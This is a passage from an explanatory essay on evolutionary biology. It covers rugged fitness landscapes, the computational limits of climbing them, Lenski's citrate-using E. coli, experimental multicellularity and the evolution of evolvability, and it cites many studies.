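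Biologists can now build nearly every variant of a small piece of a genome and measure the fitness of each. *A rugged yet easily navigable fitness landscape* (Papkou, Garcia-Pastor and colleagues, 2023) covers more than 260,000 *E. coli* genotypes in an experiment on dihydrofolate reductase, an enzyme that the antibiotic trimethoprim attacks. The experiment found 514 fitness peaks, but many uphill paths led to the highest ones. *Synthetic Approaches as Empirical Tools for Testing Evolutionary Theory* (Li, Majic and Westmann, 2026), a review that singles out this experiment, suggests that ruggedness may make evolution less predictable rather than trap it, since different populations climb different peaks.

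Short stretches of DNA where regulatory proteins bind have even more peaks. *The highly rugged yet navigable regulatory landscape of the bacterial transcription factor* covers 17,765 variants of the binding site for one such protein, TetR. Of these, 2,092 (about 12 per cent) were peaks, but only 58 peaks gave stronger repression than the natural site. *The adaptive landscapes of three global Escherichia coli transcriptional regulators* reports between 2,154 and 2,453 peaks for each of three other proteins, of which 3 to 8 per cent were stronger than the natural site. Stronger regulation does not always mean higher fitness, so a cell may do best away from these peaks. The counts may also be too high, because measurement error can make a variant look stronger than its neighbours, and a stronger neighbour may be missing from the data.

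A fitness landscape with more peaks isn't necessarily harder to climb. In *Epistatic hotspots organize antibody fitness landscape and boost evolvability*, a mutation at one site of an antibody made the landscape of the other sites more rugged but its highest peak easier to reach. In the simulations in *The promiscuity and degeneracy of ten unique RNA base-pairing rules*, on average, more than 80 per cent of populations reached the highest fitness under real RNA's pairing rules. Fewer did under most of the invented alternatives.

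Costanzo, Brown and Hartl (2011), in *Fitness Trade-Offs in the Evolution of Dihydrofolate Reductase and Drug Resistance*, however, found several peaks in the malaria parasite's version of the enzyme, and some highly resistant variants were harder to reach than others. Results can also depend on how the landscape is estimated. In *Inferring protein fitness landscapes from laboratory evolution experiments*, all 1,600 simulated climbs ended on the same peak. But the landscape was a statistical model's estimate, and a model that smooths over epistasis would give this result even if the real landscape were rugged.

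Li and colleagues also caution that a variant may work in a simplified laboratory test but fail in a whole organism. The 260,000 *E. coli* genotypes differ at only nine of about 4.6 million DNA letters. The measurements are good evidence that populations can often avoid getting trapped on fitness peaks within a single gene, but much weaker evidence about designs involving hundreds of genes.

### Climbs that take too long

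A population may fail to reach a fitness peak even when there is only one, because the climb can be extremely long. Artem Kaznatcheev developed this argument in *Computational Complexity as an Ultimate Constraint on Evolution* (2019). According to the University of Oxford's *New research using theoretical computer science to understand evolution*, he argues that interactions between genes can turn the mountain into a maze.

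A construction by the mathematicians Victor Klee and George Minty shows how a climb can become so long. Start with two genes and let fitness rise along the path 00, 10, 11, 01. To add a third gene, follow this path with the new gene at 0, switch the new gene to 1, and return along the path in reverse:

000 → 100 → 110 → 010 → 011 → 111 → 101 → 001

The path from 000 to 001 visits all eight genotypes, although the two are only one mutation apart. Fitness rises at every step, and 001 is the only peak. *Binary constraints on one additional variable can create exponential ascents* (2026) explains that each additional gene doubles the number of genotypes on the path, so with n genes it takes 2ⁿ − 1 steps. *The Time Scale of Evolutionary Innovation* puts the age of bacterial life at 3.5 billion years or more and a fast cell division at 20 to 30 minutes. Over 3.5 billion years, that allows at most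 about 92 trillion generations, fewer than the number of steps on the path with 47 genes.

No population has to take this path, and one that always moved to its fittest neighbour would go straight from 000 to 001. Kaznatcheev therefore considered populations that move to a randomly chosen fitter neighbour. He adapted a theorem by Jiří Matoušek and Tibor Szabó about certain single-peaked landscapes with n genes. From almost any start, a random climb on these landscapes takes at least e^(c∛n) steps, where c is a positive constant, even though an uphill path of at most n steps always exists. The theorem does not specify c. If c were 1, the minimum would be about 22,000 steps for a thousand genes and more than 10⁴³ for a million.

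In some landscapes, the length of every uphill path from certain starting points grows exponentially with the number of genes. Kaznatcheev showed that such landscapes exist in the NK model with K = 2. Kaznatcheev and Volgering (2026), in *All ascents exponential from valued constraint graphs of pathwidth three*, built them as chains of small groups of genes, with few interactions between groups. The difficulty comes from having to climb one mutation at a time, since a computer program that could read the full list of interactions would quickly find the best genotype in such a chain.

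Most computer scientists believe, though no one has proved, that no method can quickly solve every problem in a certain class of search problems. If they are right, every evolutionary process will be slow to find even a local peak on some landscapes with K = 2, whether or not it includes sex, drift or several mutations at once.

All these results assume a fixed landscape, on which fitness does not depend on the other organisms present. Those about uphill paths also assume that one mutation spreads at a time. The results concern worst cases, on landscapes that mathematicians designed to be hard, and nobody has shown that any organism has such a landscape. Kaznatcheev chose worst cases because biologists have no sound basis for picking the random numbers in the NK model, but this means his theorems don't show how common hard landscapes are. *When is local search both effective and efficient?*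 (Kaznatcheev and Vazquez Alferez, 2024) describes a large class of single-peaked landscapes on which random climbs are fast, though on some of them always taking the best available step is exponentially slow.

The continuing fitness gains in the Long-Term Evolution Experiment are consistent with a very long climb toward a fitness peak. According to Kaznatcheev, the benefits of the remaining mutations on a hard landscape decline slowly, as a power law. But diminishing returns and clonal interference can also produce a power law, so the fitness curve is weak evidence for a hard landscape. Kaznatcheev also argues that hard landscapes make open-ended evolution possible. Fitness could keep rising almost indefinitely on such a landscape, but rising fitness alone does not make evolution open-ended.

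### What selection can learn

The computer scientist Leslie Valiant studied the limits of selection by treating evolution as a form of learning. In his model, an organism is a rule that assigns a response to each set of conditions, and an ideal rule always gives the best response. For yes-or-no responses, performance is the share of conditions that the organism responds to correctly minus the share it gets wrong. Each generation, mutation produces a limited number of variants, which face a limited sample of conditions. If some variants outperform the current rule by more than a fixed margin, one of them replaces it. Otherwise, a variant that performs about equally well replaces it.

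Valiant calls a class of ideal rules evolvable if this process reliably gets close to any of them from any starting point in feasible time. "Feasible" means that the numbers of generations, variants and tests grow no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size and the precision required. *Statistical Queries and Statistical Algorithms* (2020) gives the main theorem, which is that the evolvable classes are exactly those a learner could find using only how well each guess correlates with the ideal.

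For example, suppose an organism senses 20 signals, each present half the time, and should make a protein only when three particular signals are all present. A rule that checks one of the three is right in 5/8 of cases, a rule that checks two is right in 7/8, and the complete rule is always right, so selection can build the rule one signal at a time. Now suppose the organism should make the protein when an odd number of the three signals is present. A rule that applies the odd-number test to only two of them is right half the time, which is no better than guessing, so partial solutions have no advantage. Valiant proved that rules of this kind, called parity functions, are not evolvable.

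This gives a precise reason why selection may never find some useful designs, but it doesn't show which biological designs resemble parity functions. In *Simulating Evolvability as a Learning Algorithm*, Fidalgo and Ye (2025) say the framework has had little empirical testing. Their own test was a computer simulation of six classes of rules.

### Designs that other parts depend on

K is fixed from the start in the NK model, but in a real lineage, more parts can come to depend on a given part as evolution adds new parts. The philosopher William Wimsatt calls this generative entrenchment.

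The recurrent laryngeal nerve, which controls most muscles of the voice box, is the best-known example of a lineage trapped in a design. On the left side of the body it leaves the brain, passes the voice box, enters the chest, loops under the aorta and runs back up the neck. In a giraffe the detour is several metres long. In fish, the corresponding nerve runs fairly directly to the gills, behind a blood vessel. As necks lengthened and the heart moved down into the chest, the vessel carried the nerve with it. Each step lengthened the nerve only slightly, while rerouting it would have required changing how the embryo lays out its nerves and arteries.

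In fewer than 1 per cent of people, the right nerve takes a shorter route, directly to the voice box, almost always because an artery on that side follows an unusual course. The misplaced artery sometimes presses on the gullet and makes swallowing difficult. Such a drawback is what one would expect if the longer route were a trap, but nobody has compared the fitness of the two layouts.

Many more parts depend on the genetic code. Cells read genes in three-letter units called codons, and each of the 64 codons stands for an amino acid or marks the end of a protein. Francis Crick argued in *The origin of the genetic code* (1968) that the code froze because changing the meaning of a codon would alter a great many proteins at once. But in human mitochondria, which supply most of the cell's energy, a codon that normally ends a protein stands for an amino acid, and some yeasts have reassigned another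 codon. A codon is easier to reassign if it has first become rare.

Engineers can make larger changes. In *Total synthesis of Escherichia coli with a recoded genome* (2019), Fredens, Wang and colleagues replaced more than 18,000 codons so that the bacterium needed only 61 of the 64 possible codons. It survived but grew more slowly than its parent. Although the natural code is frozen, it limits the damage from errors well. Freeland and Hurst estimated in *The genetic code is one in a million* (1998) that only about one random code in a million would do better.

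Rubisco, the enzyme plants use to capture carbon dioxide, is a more disputed case. It processes only a few molecules a second, and in many plants about a quarter of its reactions take up oxygen by mistake, which wastes energy and carbon. The enzyme arose when the air contained very little oxygen, and biologists have often described it as stuck with a design that suited that air. Tcherkez, Farquhar and Andrews (2006), in *Despite slow catalysis and confused substrate specificity*, proposed instead that distinguishing the two gases requires a slower reaction. If so, Rubisco may already be close to the best possible compromise between speed and accuracy, rather than trapped in an inferior design.

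Recent evidence suggests that Rubisco can still improve. *Rubisco is evolving for improved catalytic efficiency and CO₂ assimilation in plants* (Bouvier, Emms and Kelly, 2024) estimates that the main part of the enzyme changes by only one amino acid every 7.2 million years in flowering plants. These changes have made it faster and more selective. *A map of the rubisco biochemical landscape* (Prywes and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of more than 99 per cent of the possible single amino-acid changes in a bacterial version. A few made the enzyme bind carbon dioxide more strongly, although a change that improves one property may worsen another. Rubisco therefore seems to be improving very slowly rather than trapped, at least in flowering plants. Plants have also compensated for its limits through other genes. Maize and many others concentrate carbon dioxide around their Rubisco, and this ability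 has evolved more than 60 times.

### Evolutionary dead ends

Some changes help a lineage at first but make it less adaptable later. A plant that fertilizes itself needs no partner and passes on two copies of its genes to each seed. But its descendants become genetically uniform, so recombination has little variation to reshuffle. In a fully asexual lineage, each individual also inherits all its parent's harmful mutations. If the type with the fewest harmful mutations dies out by chance, only a rare reverse mutation can restore it. These mutations therefore tend to accumulate, a process called Muller's ratchet.

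Goldberg, Kohn and colleagues studied the long-term effects of self-fertilization in the nightshade family, which includes potatoes and tomatoes, in *Species selection maintains self-incompatibility* (2010). From a family tree of living species, they inferred that species able to fertilize themselves split into new species more often than the others but died out even more often, so the others diversified faster overall. However, Goldberg and Daniel Rabosky later showed in *Model inadequacy and mistaken inferences of trait-dependent speciation* (2015) that such methods often find a link between a trait and diversification where none exists.

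An experiment with the worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* avoids this problem. In *Running with the Red Queen* (2011), Morran, Schmidt and colleagues exposed worms to a harmful bacterium that evolved along with them. Populations of worms that could only self-fertilize died out within 20 generations, while populations in which worms mated with males survived. Few self-fertilizing species face such a dangerous pathogen in every generation, so the experiment shows how self-fertilization can become a dead end but not how often it does.

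The most famous exceptions are the bdelloid rotifers, a group of hundreds of microscopic species that has existed for tens of millions of years. Nobody has found a male, but their genomes contain many genes from bacteria, fungi and plants, and genetic surveys suggest that individuals of at least one species sometimes exchange genes. Bdelloids may have lasted because they are not completely asexual. Lenski's asexual bacteria are also still improving, but they live in populations of millions, where harmful mutations accumulate very slowly through Muller's ratchet.

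### How fast can a population follow a moving target?

The standard formula for the response of a trait to selection is the breeder's equation:

R = h²S

S is the average trait value of the individuals that breed minus the average of the whole population. The heritability h² is the share of the trait's variation that reliably passes to offspring, and R is the change in the average from one generation to the next. If fish average 30 cm, the breeders average 32 cm and h² is 0.4, the next generation averages 30.8 cm.

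Now suppose the environment changes steadily, so that the best value of the trait moves a distance k every generation. The population falls behind at first. As the gap widens, selection becomes stronger and the population evolves faster, until it moves at the same speed as the optimum but some distance behind. Lynch and Lande analysed this situation in *Evolution and extinction in response to environmental change* (1993). In a simple version of such models, the final lag L and the population's growth rate r are:

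L = kV/G

r = r_max − L²/(2V)

G is the heritable variation in the trait, r_max is the growth rate without a lag, and a larger V means that fitness falls more gently with distance from the optimum. The population shrinks if r is negative, which happens when k exceeds a critical rate:

k_c = G√(2r_max/V)

In this example, the trait is measured in units of its standard deviation in the population, and G = 0.4, V = 20 and r_max = 0.1. If the optimum moves 0.02 standard deviations a generation, the population trails it by one standard deviation and can still grow by about 7.5 per cent a generation. The critical rate is 0.04. At 0.05 the lag approaches 2.5 standard deviations, and the population eventually shrinks by about 5 per cent a generation until it dies out, even though it evolves faster than the population that survived at 0.02. Random fluctuations and the loss of variation in small populations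 lower the critical rate further, as Bürger and Lynch found in *Evolution and extinction in a changing environment* (1995).

A population that starts shrinking after a sudden change survives only if a type that can grow in the new conditions spreads in time. Biologists call this evolutionary rescue. Suppose 100,000 individuals decline by 10 per cent a generation, one birth in a million produces a suitable mutant, and each mutant has a one in ten chance of founding a lasting lineage. About 900,000 births would occur before extinction, so the chance of rescue is about 9 per cent. If the decline is only 1 per cent a generation, there are almost 10 million births and the chance rises to about 63 per cent.

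Slower change can also allow adaptations that fast change prevents. In *Evolutionary rescue from extinction is contingent on a lower rate of environmental change* (2013), Lindsey, Gallie and colleagues exposed more than 1,200 populations of *E. coli* to the antibiotic rifampicin, raising the dose to 190 micrograms per millilitre at different speeds. More populations survived when the dose rose slowly. The researchers then rebuilt combinations of the survivors' mutations and found that some resistant genotypes could not evolve under a rapid rise, because the intermediate steps towards them worked only at low doses.

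### The paradox of stasis

If a population followed its optimum in one direction at 0.02 standard deviations a generation, it would move 20,000 standard deviations in a million generations. At that pace, human height would increase by about a metre every 700 generations. Biologists often measure strong selection in the wild, most traits are heritable, and populations can change quickly over a few decades. Yet many fossil lineages show little net change over about a million years, a mismatch known as the paradox of stasis.

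Estes and Arnold (2007, *Resolving the paradox of stasis*) compared six models with a large collection of measured changes, over periods from a few generations to ten million generations. Neither drift nor an optimum that moved steadily in one direction explained the data. The best model had an optimum that moved within fixed limits. In that model, a population can evolve quickly whenever the optimum shifts, but the limits keep its net change small.

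Uyeda, Hansen and colleagues (2011) extended the comparison in *The million-year wait for macroevolutionary bursts*, with more than 8,000 measurements of body size in mammals, birds, lizards and snakes. Over intervals shorter than about a million years, changes were often rapid but stayed within bounds, while over longer intervals differences accumulated. A model with bounded fluctuations and rare, lasting bursts fitted the data best. The researchers suggest that a burst occurs when a lineage moves permanently into a new way of life. The data show the size and timing of the changes but not their causes, so other explanations remain possible.

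Some measured selection may be misleading. For example, well-fed animals may be both larger and more fertile, which looks like selection for size even if large parents do not have larger young. Genetic links between traits can also hold evolution back. A bird population, for example, may have heritable variation in both wing length and body weight but very little in wing length at a given weight. *Evolvability predicts macroevolution under fluctuating selection* (Holstad, Voje and colleagues, 2024) supports some role for genetic limits, since traits with more heritable variation had diverged more between populations and, to a lesser extent, between species. But a general shortage of heritable variation would also prevent the rapid short-term changes that do occur.

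Douglas Futuyma proposed another explanation in *On the role of species in anagenesis* (1987). Local populations adapt to local conditions, but their differences disappear when climates shift and the populations mix again. A change lasts only if the population has become a separate species that no longer interbreeds with its relatives. Bounded optima and mixing populations can leave much the same fossil record, so distinguishing them requires evidence of how often diverging populations have merged.

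## Where do new kinds of function and organism come from?

Selection can make an enzyme faster or a leg longer, but it cannot improve a function that no organism performs yet. The function first has to appear, at least weakly, in some other way. It may start in a spare copy of a gene or in an old part that happens to be useful for something else. Mutations with no visible effect can also make it possible for later mutations to produce a new function.

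### Duplication, reuse and neutral change

A gene with an essential function is hard to adapt to a new one, because changes that help with the new function often harm the old one. A second copy removes this conflict. In *Evolution by Gene Duplication* (1970), the geneticist Susumu Ohno argued that one copy can keep the old function while the other collects mutations until it acquires a new one. But mutations will usually disable an unneeded copy long before they make it useful.

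Näsvall, Sun and colleagues tested a version of the idea that avoids this difficulty in *Real-time evolution of new genes by innovation, amplification, and divergence* (2012). They started with a gene in the bacterium *Salmonella enterica* whose enzyme carried out two reactions, both poorly. One reaction helps make the amino acid histidine, and the other helps make tryptophan. The researchers deleted the gene that normally handles the tryptophan reaction and grew the bacteria without either amino acid. Cells with extra copies of the two-purpose gene made more enzyme and grew faster, so the copies were useful from the start. Within 3,000 generations, some lineages had one copy specialized for each reaction, while others had improved enzymes that did both. The experiment shows how a weak second function can become a separate gene. It doesn't show how many enzymes have a weak second function,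 because the researchers chose a gene whose enzyme already had one.

A part can also take on a second job without changing. The lens of a duck's eye contains a lot of epsilon-crystallin, a protein that helps bend light. Hendriks, Mulders and colleagues found in *Duck lens ε-crystallin and lactate dehydrogenase B4 are identical* (1988) that this protein is an enzyme that other cells use to process sugar, and that the same gene encodes it in both roles. A lens needs a dense, clear solution of stable protein, and this enzyme dissolves well and keeps its shape. A mutation probably first raised the gene's activity in lens cells, the extra protein slightly improved the lens, and selection then favoured more of it. Biologists call such reuse exaptation.

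The third route is through neutral networks, which are sets of genotypes that share a phenotype and are linked by single mutations. An RNA molecule of 100 letters has 300 single-mutation neighbours, since each letter can change to three others. After one neutral mutation, 297 of its 300 neighbours are sequences that used to be two mutations away. Most of them will do nothing new, but a population spread across the network is within one mutation of many more phenotypes than a population with a single genotype.

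In *One sequence, two ribozymes* (2000), Schultes and Bartel showed how far such a network can reach. They designed an RNA sequence that can fold into either of two unrelated shapes, one that joins RNA strands and one that cuts itself. They traced a path of small changes from this sequence back to a known RNA enzyme of each kind, and the molecules stayed active along the way. In *Cryptic genetic variation promotes rapid evolutionary adaptation in an RNA enzyme* (2011), Hayden, Ferrada and Wagner tested whether accumulated variation speeds adaptation. They let populations of an RNA enzyme accumulate mutations while selection preserved its usual activity. When the enzyme had to work on an unfamiliar chemical, these populations adapted faster than one without the accumulated variation, because some of their variants already happened to suit the new task.

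### How *E. coli* came to eat citrate

The best-documented new function in a living population is the ability of *E. coli* to grow on citrate when oxygen is present, which evolved through duplication and reuse in Lenski's Long-Term Evolution Experiment. *E. coli* has the enzymes to digest citrate but normally cannot bring it into the cell when oxygen is present. The experiment's medium contains about twelve times as many molecules of citrate as of glucose. Blount (2011), in *The evolution of a key innovation in an experimental population of Escherichia coli*, traces the citrate to a recipe from around 1950, whose inventor added it to make penicillin kill bacteria more efficiently.

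In January 2003, one of the twelve flasks turned unusually cloudy. The laboratory suspected contamination, discarded the population and restarted it from the frozen sample of generation 33,000. Within three weeks it turned cloudy again, and tests confirmed that *E. coli* was growing on citrate.

*Genomic analysis of a key innovation in an experimental Escherichia coli population* (Blount, Barrick and colleagues, 2012) divides the evolution of a new function into three steps. Potentiation made the function accessible, actualization produced it in a weak form, and refinement made it effective.

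The actualizing mutation, present by generation 31,500, duplicated a stretch of 2,933 DNA letters that includes *citT*. This gene encodes a transporter that brings citrate into the cell in exchange for another compound, such as succinate. *E. coli* normally makes the transporter only when oxygen is absent. The duplication put the second copy of *citT* behind the promoter, or on-switch, of a neighbouring gene that is active when oxygen is present, so the cell could make the transporter in oxygen and needed no new protein.

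To test this explanation, the researchers inserted the new arrangement into a related clone that could not use citrate. The clone then barely grew on citrate, and it started more than 60 hours after the glucose ran out, which is far too late in an experiment with daily transfers. It still had an advantage of about 1 per cent over its parent.

Growth on citrate then improved quickly. Citrate users from the next 1,500 generations carried up to nine copies of the new arrangement, and adding many copies to the related clone made it grow well on citrate. Leon, D'Alton and colleagues (2018), in *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment is contingent on maintaining adaptive potential*, also credit a mutation that switched on a pump for succinate. The pump brings back succinate the cell has exported, and the cell can exchange it for more citrate. Blount and colleagues had doubted that this mutation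 caused the population to expand, because a clone without it grew better on citrate. By either account, citrate users dominated the flask soon after generation 33,000, and the population was several times larger than before.

Evidence for the potentiating step comes from replaying evolution. The researchers revived 270 clones from different points in the population's history and let them evolve again. Thirteen of the clones, all from generation 20,000 or later, produced a total of 17 citrate-using mutants. According to Blount, none appeared among 8.4 trillion cells of the ancestor or among 9 trillion cells from 60 clones from the first 15,000 generations. The outcome also depended on lineage. Among clones from generation 20,000 onward that the researchers could place on the family tree, 8 of 37 from the lineage that originally produced citrate users produced them again, compared with 4 of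 152 from two other lineages.

Earlier mutations could have made the duplication more likely or more useful once it occurred. Blount and colleagues found clear evidence that they made it more useful. When they put many copies of the new arrangement into the ancestor and clones from all three lineages, only the clone from the successful lineage grew well on citrate. The replayed mutants had also activated *citT* in various ways, including insertions of mobile DNA, so the earlier mutations had not simply prepared the genome for one particular duplication. *Fine-tuning citrate synthase flux potentiates and refines metabolic innovation in the Lenski evolution experiment* identifies one contributor, a mutation that helped the bacteria grow on acetate and the first weak citrate users avoid extinction.

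Leon and colleagues inserted a single active copy of *citT* into clones from throughout the population's history. It seemed to raise the ancestor's fitness by about 1 per cent, though the evidence for any benefit was weak. It was harmful in 11 of 23 later clones, and in five of those it cut fitness by more than 20 per cent. The researchers conclude that competition blocked citrate use at first, because mutations that improved growth on glucose were much more beneficial. In their account, the population then acquired mutations that made the first step towards citrate use harmful. Citrate users could succeed only after further mutations had reversed this effect and adaptation on glucose had slowed enough for weak citrate users to survive until they improved.

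### How rare was the innovation?

In *Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype*, Minnich and Hovde (2025) reject the claim that citrate use depended on rare earlier mutations. They grew a different strain of *E. coli*, K-12, with citrate as its only source of carbon, and citrate users arose within 12 to 100 generations. When they used a medium with glucose but transferred the bacteria weekly instead of daily, citrate users appeared after one or two transfers. The longer interval gives cells with extra copies of *citT* more time to multiply. K-12 also needs one fewer mutation, because a gene that controls the succinate pump works in K-12 but is broken in Lenski's strain. Minnich and Hovde think that all twelve of Lenski's populations would probably have evolved citrate use rapidly if he had started with K-12.

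Their experiments show that some *E. coli* easily evolve citrate use when conditions favor a weak first step. But the difference between strains cannot explain the replays, in which early and late clones of the same strain faced the same conditions and only late ones evolved citrate use. The broken gene is also a historical accident that affected what could evolve later. In Lenski's strain, under daily transfers, citrate use rarely evolved, and earlier mutations made it more likely.

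### Comparing the routes in simulated viruses

For most lineages, no one has a complete record of the mutations that led to a new function. Banse, Elena and Beslon (2024), in *Innovation in viruses*, therefore used a simulation that records every mutation. They let 30 populations of virus-like genomes adapt to a constant environment, ran 30 copies of each under the same conditions, and analysed 25,000 generations of every run. Most runs gained practically no fitness. In the others, they looked for moves from one fitness peak to a higher one, and for the mutation that began each move. They counted a genotype as a peak if no single-letter change would increase its fitness.

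| First mutation of the move | Number of moves | Average gain in fitness |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 383 | 0.0037 |
| Neutral or nearly so | 61 | 0.0022 |
| Beneficial | 175 | 0.0059 |

The populations started with an average fitness of 0.056. They crossed fitness valleys about six times as often as they drifted along neutral networks, but the type of mutation mattered more than whether it was harmful. Moves that began with a duplication gained almost ten times as much fitness as the others. A quarter of established duplications began one of these moves, compared with fewer than 2 per cent of single-letter changes. Only 11 of the 261 established duplications copied a whole gene, as in Ohno's account. Many more lengthened an existing gene or built a new one out of fragments.

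The 175 beneficial first steps were all insertions, deletions or larger rearrangements, so these populations were on peaks only in the sense that no single-letter change would help them. The low count of neutral changes may not carry over to other organisms, because the simulated genomes averaged about three non-coding letters and faced very strong selection, which made neutral mutations rare.

### How organisms create opportunities for others

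The citrate users also changed the environment for the bacteria that could not use citrate. *Replaying Evolution to Test the Cause of Extinction of One Ecotype* (Turner, Blount and Lenski, 2015) reports that these bacteria lived on glucose and on carbon compounds that the citrate users released. The two types coexisted for more than 10,000 generations before the non-users died out.

Another of Lenski's populations split without any new food. Blount describes two types that have coexisted since before generation 6,000. One grows faster on glucose but dies more often once the glucose is gone, and the other lives partly off the first type's dead cells. Lenski had kept the glucose concentration low partly to prevent such interactions. Microbes alter their surroundings through what they consume and excrete, and this changes which mutations are useful. McDonald (2019), in *Microbial Experimental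 Evolution*, suggests that this feedback could help explain why adaptation continues for so long.

The same thing happened on a global scale when photosynthetic bacteria began to fill the air with oxygen more than two billion years ago. The oxygen poisoned many organisms but allowed others to get far more energy from their food. Organisms therefore create opportunities as well as using them up, although the fate of the non-users shows that such an opportunity can disappear.

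### New units of selection

Evolution can also produce new kinds of individual. A unit of selection is anything that reproduces, varies and passes on its differences. In *The Major Transitions in Evolution* (1995), John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry described several times when such units joined into larger ones. For example, bacteria living inside other cells became mitochondria, and single cells formed multicellular bodies. After such a transition, units that once reproduced alone can reproduce only as parts of the larger one.

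The main obstacle is competition inside the group. Suppose 1 per cent of the cells in a body are mutants that multiply 10 per cent faster than the rest and contribute nothing. After 50 generations they make up about 54 per cent of the cells. If groups reproduce by splitting into mixed clumps, the mutants spread to the new groups too. But if each new group grows from a single cell, its cells all start with the same genes, so groups founded by a mutant do badly and selection between groups can remove them.

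Ratcliff, Denison and colleagues watched an early stage of such a transition in *Experimental evolution of multicellularity* (2012). Every day they let tubes of baker's yeast stand briefly and transferred only the cells at the bottom. Clusters sink faster than single cells, and within 60 days they had taken over in all ten populations. Daughter cells stay attached to their mothers, which produces clusters that branch like snowflakes. When a cluster becomes crowded, a branch breaks off and grows into a new cluster. All the cells in the branch descend from the one at its base, so the way the yeast grows is enough to create a single-cell bottleneck.

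The experiment has continued. *De novo evolution of macroscopic multicellularity* (Bozdag, Zamani-Dahaj and colleagues, 2023) reports that after 600 daily rounds, clusters unable to use oxygen had become about 20,000 times larger and were visible to the naked eye. Their cells had grown longer and their branches had become entangled, which made the clusters about 10,000 times tougher. *Genome duplication in a long-term multicellularity evolution experiment* (Tong and colleagues, 2025) follows the yeast to 1,000 days. Within the first 50 days, populations evolved a doubled set of chromosomes, which enlarged the cells and hence the clusters. Doubled genomes are usually unstable in laboratory yeast, but these persisted for the remaining 950 days and later helped the clusters reach visible size.

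Some useful features arise without selection for them. *Metabolically driven flows enable exponential growth in macroscopic multicellular yeast* (2025) describes how large clusters of yeast cells change the density of the liquid around them as they feed. This creates currents that bring in fresh nutrients, although the yeast has no organ for moving fluid.

Snowflake yeast lacks the many specialized cell types of animals and plants, and it became multicellular because the researchers selected for fast sinking. Herron, Borin and colleagues used a more natural pressure in *De novo origins of multicellularity in response to predation* (2019). They grew a single-celled alga with a predator that swallows small prey, and two of five populations evolved multicellular forms within a year. The first steps towards multicellularity therefore seem fairly easy, but these experiments provide much less evidence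 about how hard it is to evolve a complex body.

### Can anyone list the next possible functions?

Stuart Kauffman, who developed the NK model, uses the term "adjacent possible" for everything one step away from what exists now. Each new thing brings others within reach, so the adjacent possible grows as evolution explores it. In *No entailing laws, but enablement in the evolution of the biosphere* (2012), Giuseppe Longo, Maël Montévil and Kauffman claim that nobody could list the next possible functions in advance, even in principle.

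Longo, Montévil and Kauffman give the example of the swim bladder, a gas-filled sac that keeps a fish at a given depth and probably evolved from a lung. A lung has indefinitely many properties, any of which might become useful in some circumstances. Which ones count as functions depends on which turn out to help an organism survive. Once swim bladders exist, other organisms can live in them, as a parasitic worm does in eels. Longo, Montévil and Kauffman argue that without a list of possible functions, nobody can assign probabilities to them, so no law can determine the course of evolution.

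A sceptic can reply that a large enough space of possibilities, fixed in advance, would look the same to an observer. In *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995), the philosopher Daniel Dennett imagines a library of all possible genomes, of which evolution explores only a small part. There are about 10¹³⁰ possible chains of 100 amino acids. If 10⁴⁰ organisms had each tried a different one, they would have tested one in 10⁹⁰. An observer would keep finding proteins that nobody had seen before, although a short computer program could, given enough time, print the complete list. Endless surprise is therefore not evidence against a space of possibilities fixed from the start.

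Kauffman accepts that sequences can be listed. His claim is about functions, and what a protein does depends on the cell, the organism and everything around it. The sceptic can include all of that in the description. Each entry then covers an organism and its entire environment, and the laws of physics determine what happens next. This makes the space of possibilities much larger, but it is still fixed.

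Even so, there may be no general way to pick out the entries that contain a useful function. Similarly, all possible programs can be listed, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can tell which of them will eventually stop. If biological functions are like this, Kauffman is right that we cannot list them in advance, but the possibilities could still be fixed.

Some new functions are predictable. Lenski's group had thought citrate use might evolve, and another researcher had reported a citrate-using mutant of *E. coli* in 1982. But the group could not have predicted which flask it would appear in, or when. The claim that no functions can be listed is therefore too strong, while the weaker claim that no list would be complete is hard to test. Who is right may matter little for the future of evolution, because exploring a finite space as large as that of proteins would take far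 longer than the Earth will last.

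## Can the capacity to adapt itself evolve?

The mutations that prepared one of Lenski's populations for citrate use spread before any of its cells could eat citrate, so selection cannot have favoured them for that ability. Selection has the same difficulty favouring adaptability in general, because the benefits come later and selection depends on reproductive success now. Suppose a gene would help a lineage adapt to a drought 500 generations away but lowers its carriers' fitness by 1 per cent until then. When the drought comes, the ratio of carriers to non-carriers will have fallen to less than a hundredth of its starting value, and the gene may well have been lost.

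According to Pelabon, Sztepanacz and colleagues (2025), biologists first recognized in the 1990s that the ability to evolve needs an explanation. Selection for traits with delayed benefits, such as this ability, is called second-order selection. Biologists have speculated for decades that it shapes adaptability, but with little experimental evidence (Andreas Wagner, 2022).

### How a later benefit can matter now

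A gene that makes improvements more likely can spread along with the improvements. Conrad (1990), in *The geometry of evolution*, calls this hitchhiking. Suppose one bacterium in 10,000 has faulty DNA repair and mutates 100 times as often as the rest. These cells produce about 1 per cent of the population's new useful mutations. If one of those mutations spreads through the whole population, the faulty repair gene spreads with it, because asexual descendants inherit both. In a sexual population, recombination soon separates the two, so hitchhiking is much weaker.

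Conrad was mainly interested in how an organism's parts fit together. If a particular mutation occurs once in ten billion copies, a change that needs two such mutations at once takes about ten billion times longer than one that can happen one mutation at a time. An arrangement of parts that lets an improvement happen in single steps therefore makes it far more likely, and the arrangement then spreads along with the improvement.

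Competition between lineages can favour adaptability over longer periods. In one of Lenski's populations, the lineage that eventually won was 6.3 per cent less fit than its rival at generation 500, and would have died out within about another 350 generations had the gap stayed the same. When Lenski's group restarted evolution from both lineages many times, the less fit one tended to improve more, so it could win if it survived until its next large improvement. Its rival tended to improve less, apparently because one of its mutations had reduced the value of some later improvements.

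Adaptability can also be a by-product of selection for a trait that is useful now. In *Selection enhances protein evolvability by increasing mutational robustness and foldability* (2020), Zheng, Guo and Wagner evolved a yellow fluorescent protein under weak or strong selection for yellow fluorescence, then selected for green. The populations that had been under strong selection evolved green fluorescence fastest. They had accumulated mutations that helped the protein fold, which also made it more tolerant of further mutations.

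### The price of a high mutation rate

Six of the twelve populations in the Long-Term Evolution Experiment evolved mutation rates about 100 times the ancestor's, according to *Changes in Intrinsic Antibiotic Susceptibility during a Long-Term Evolution Experiment*. The increases came from mutations that damaged either the system that corrects mismatched DNA letters or the one that removes oxidized DNA building blocks. These mutations probably spread by hitchhiking, which means they were inherited along with beneficial mutations in the same genome.

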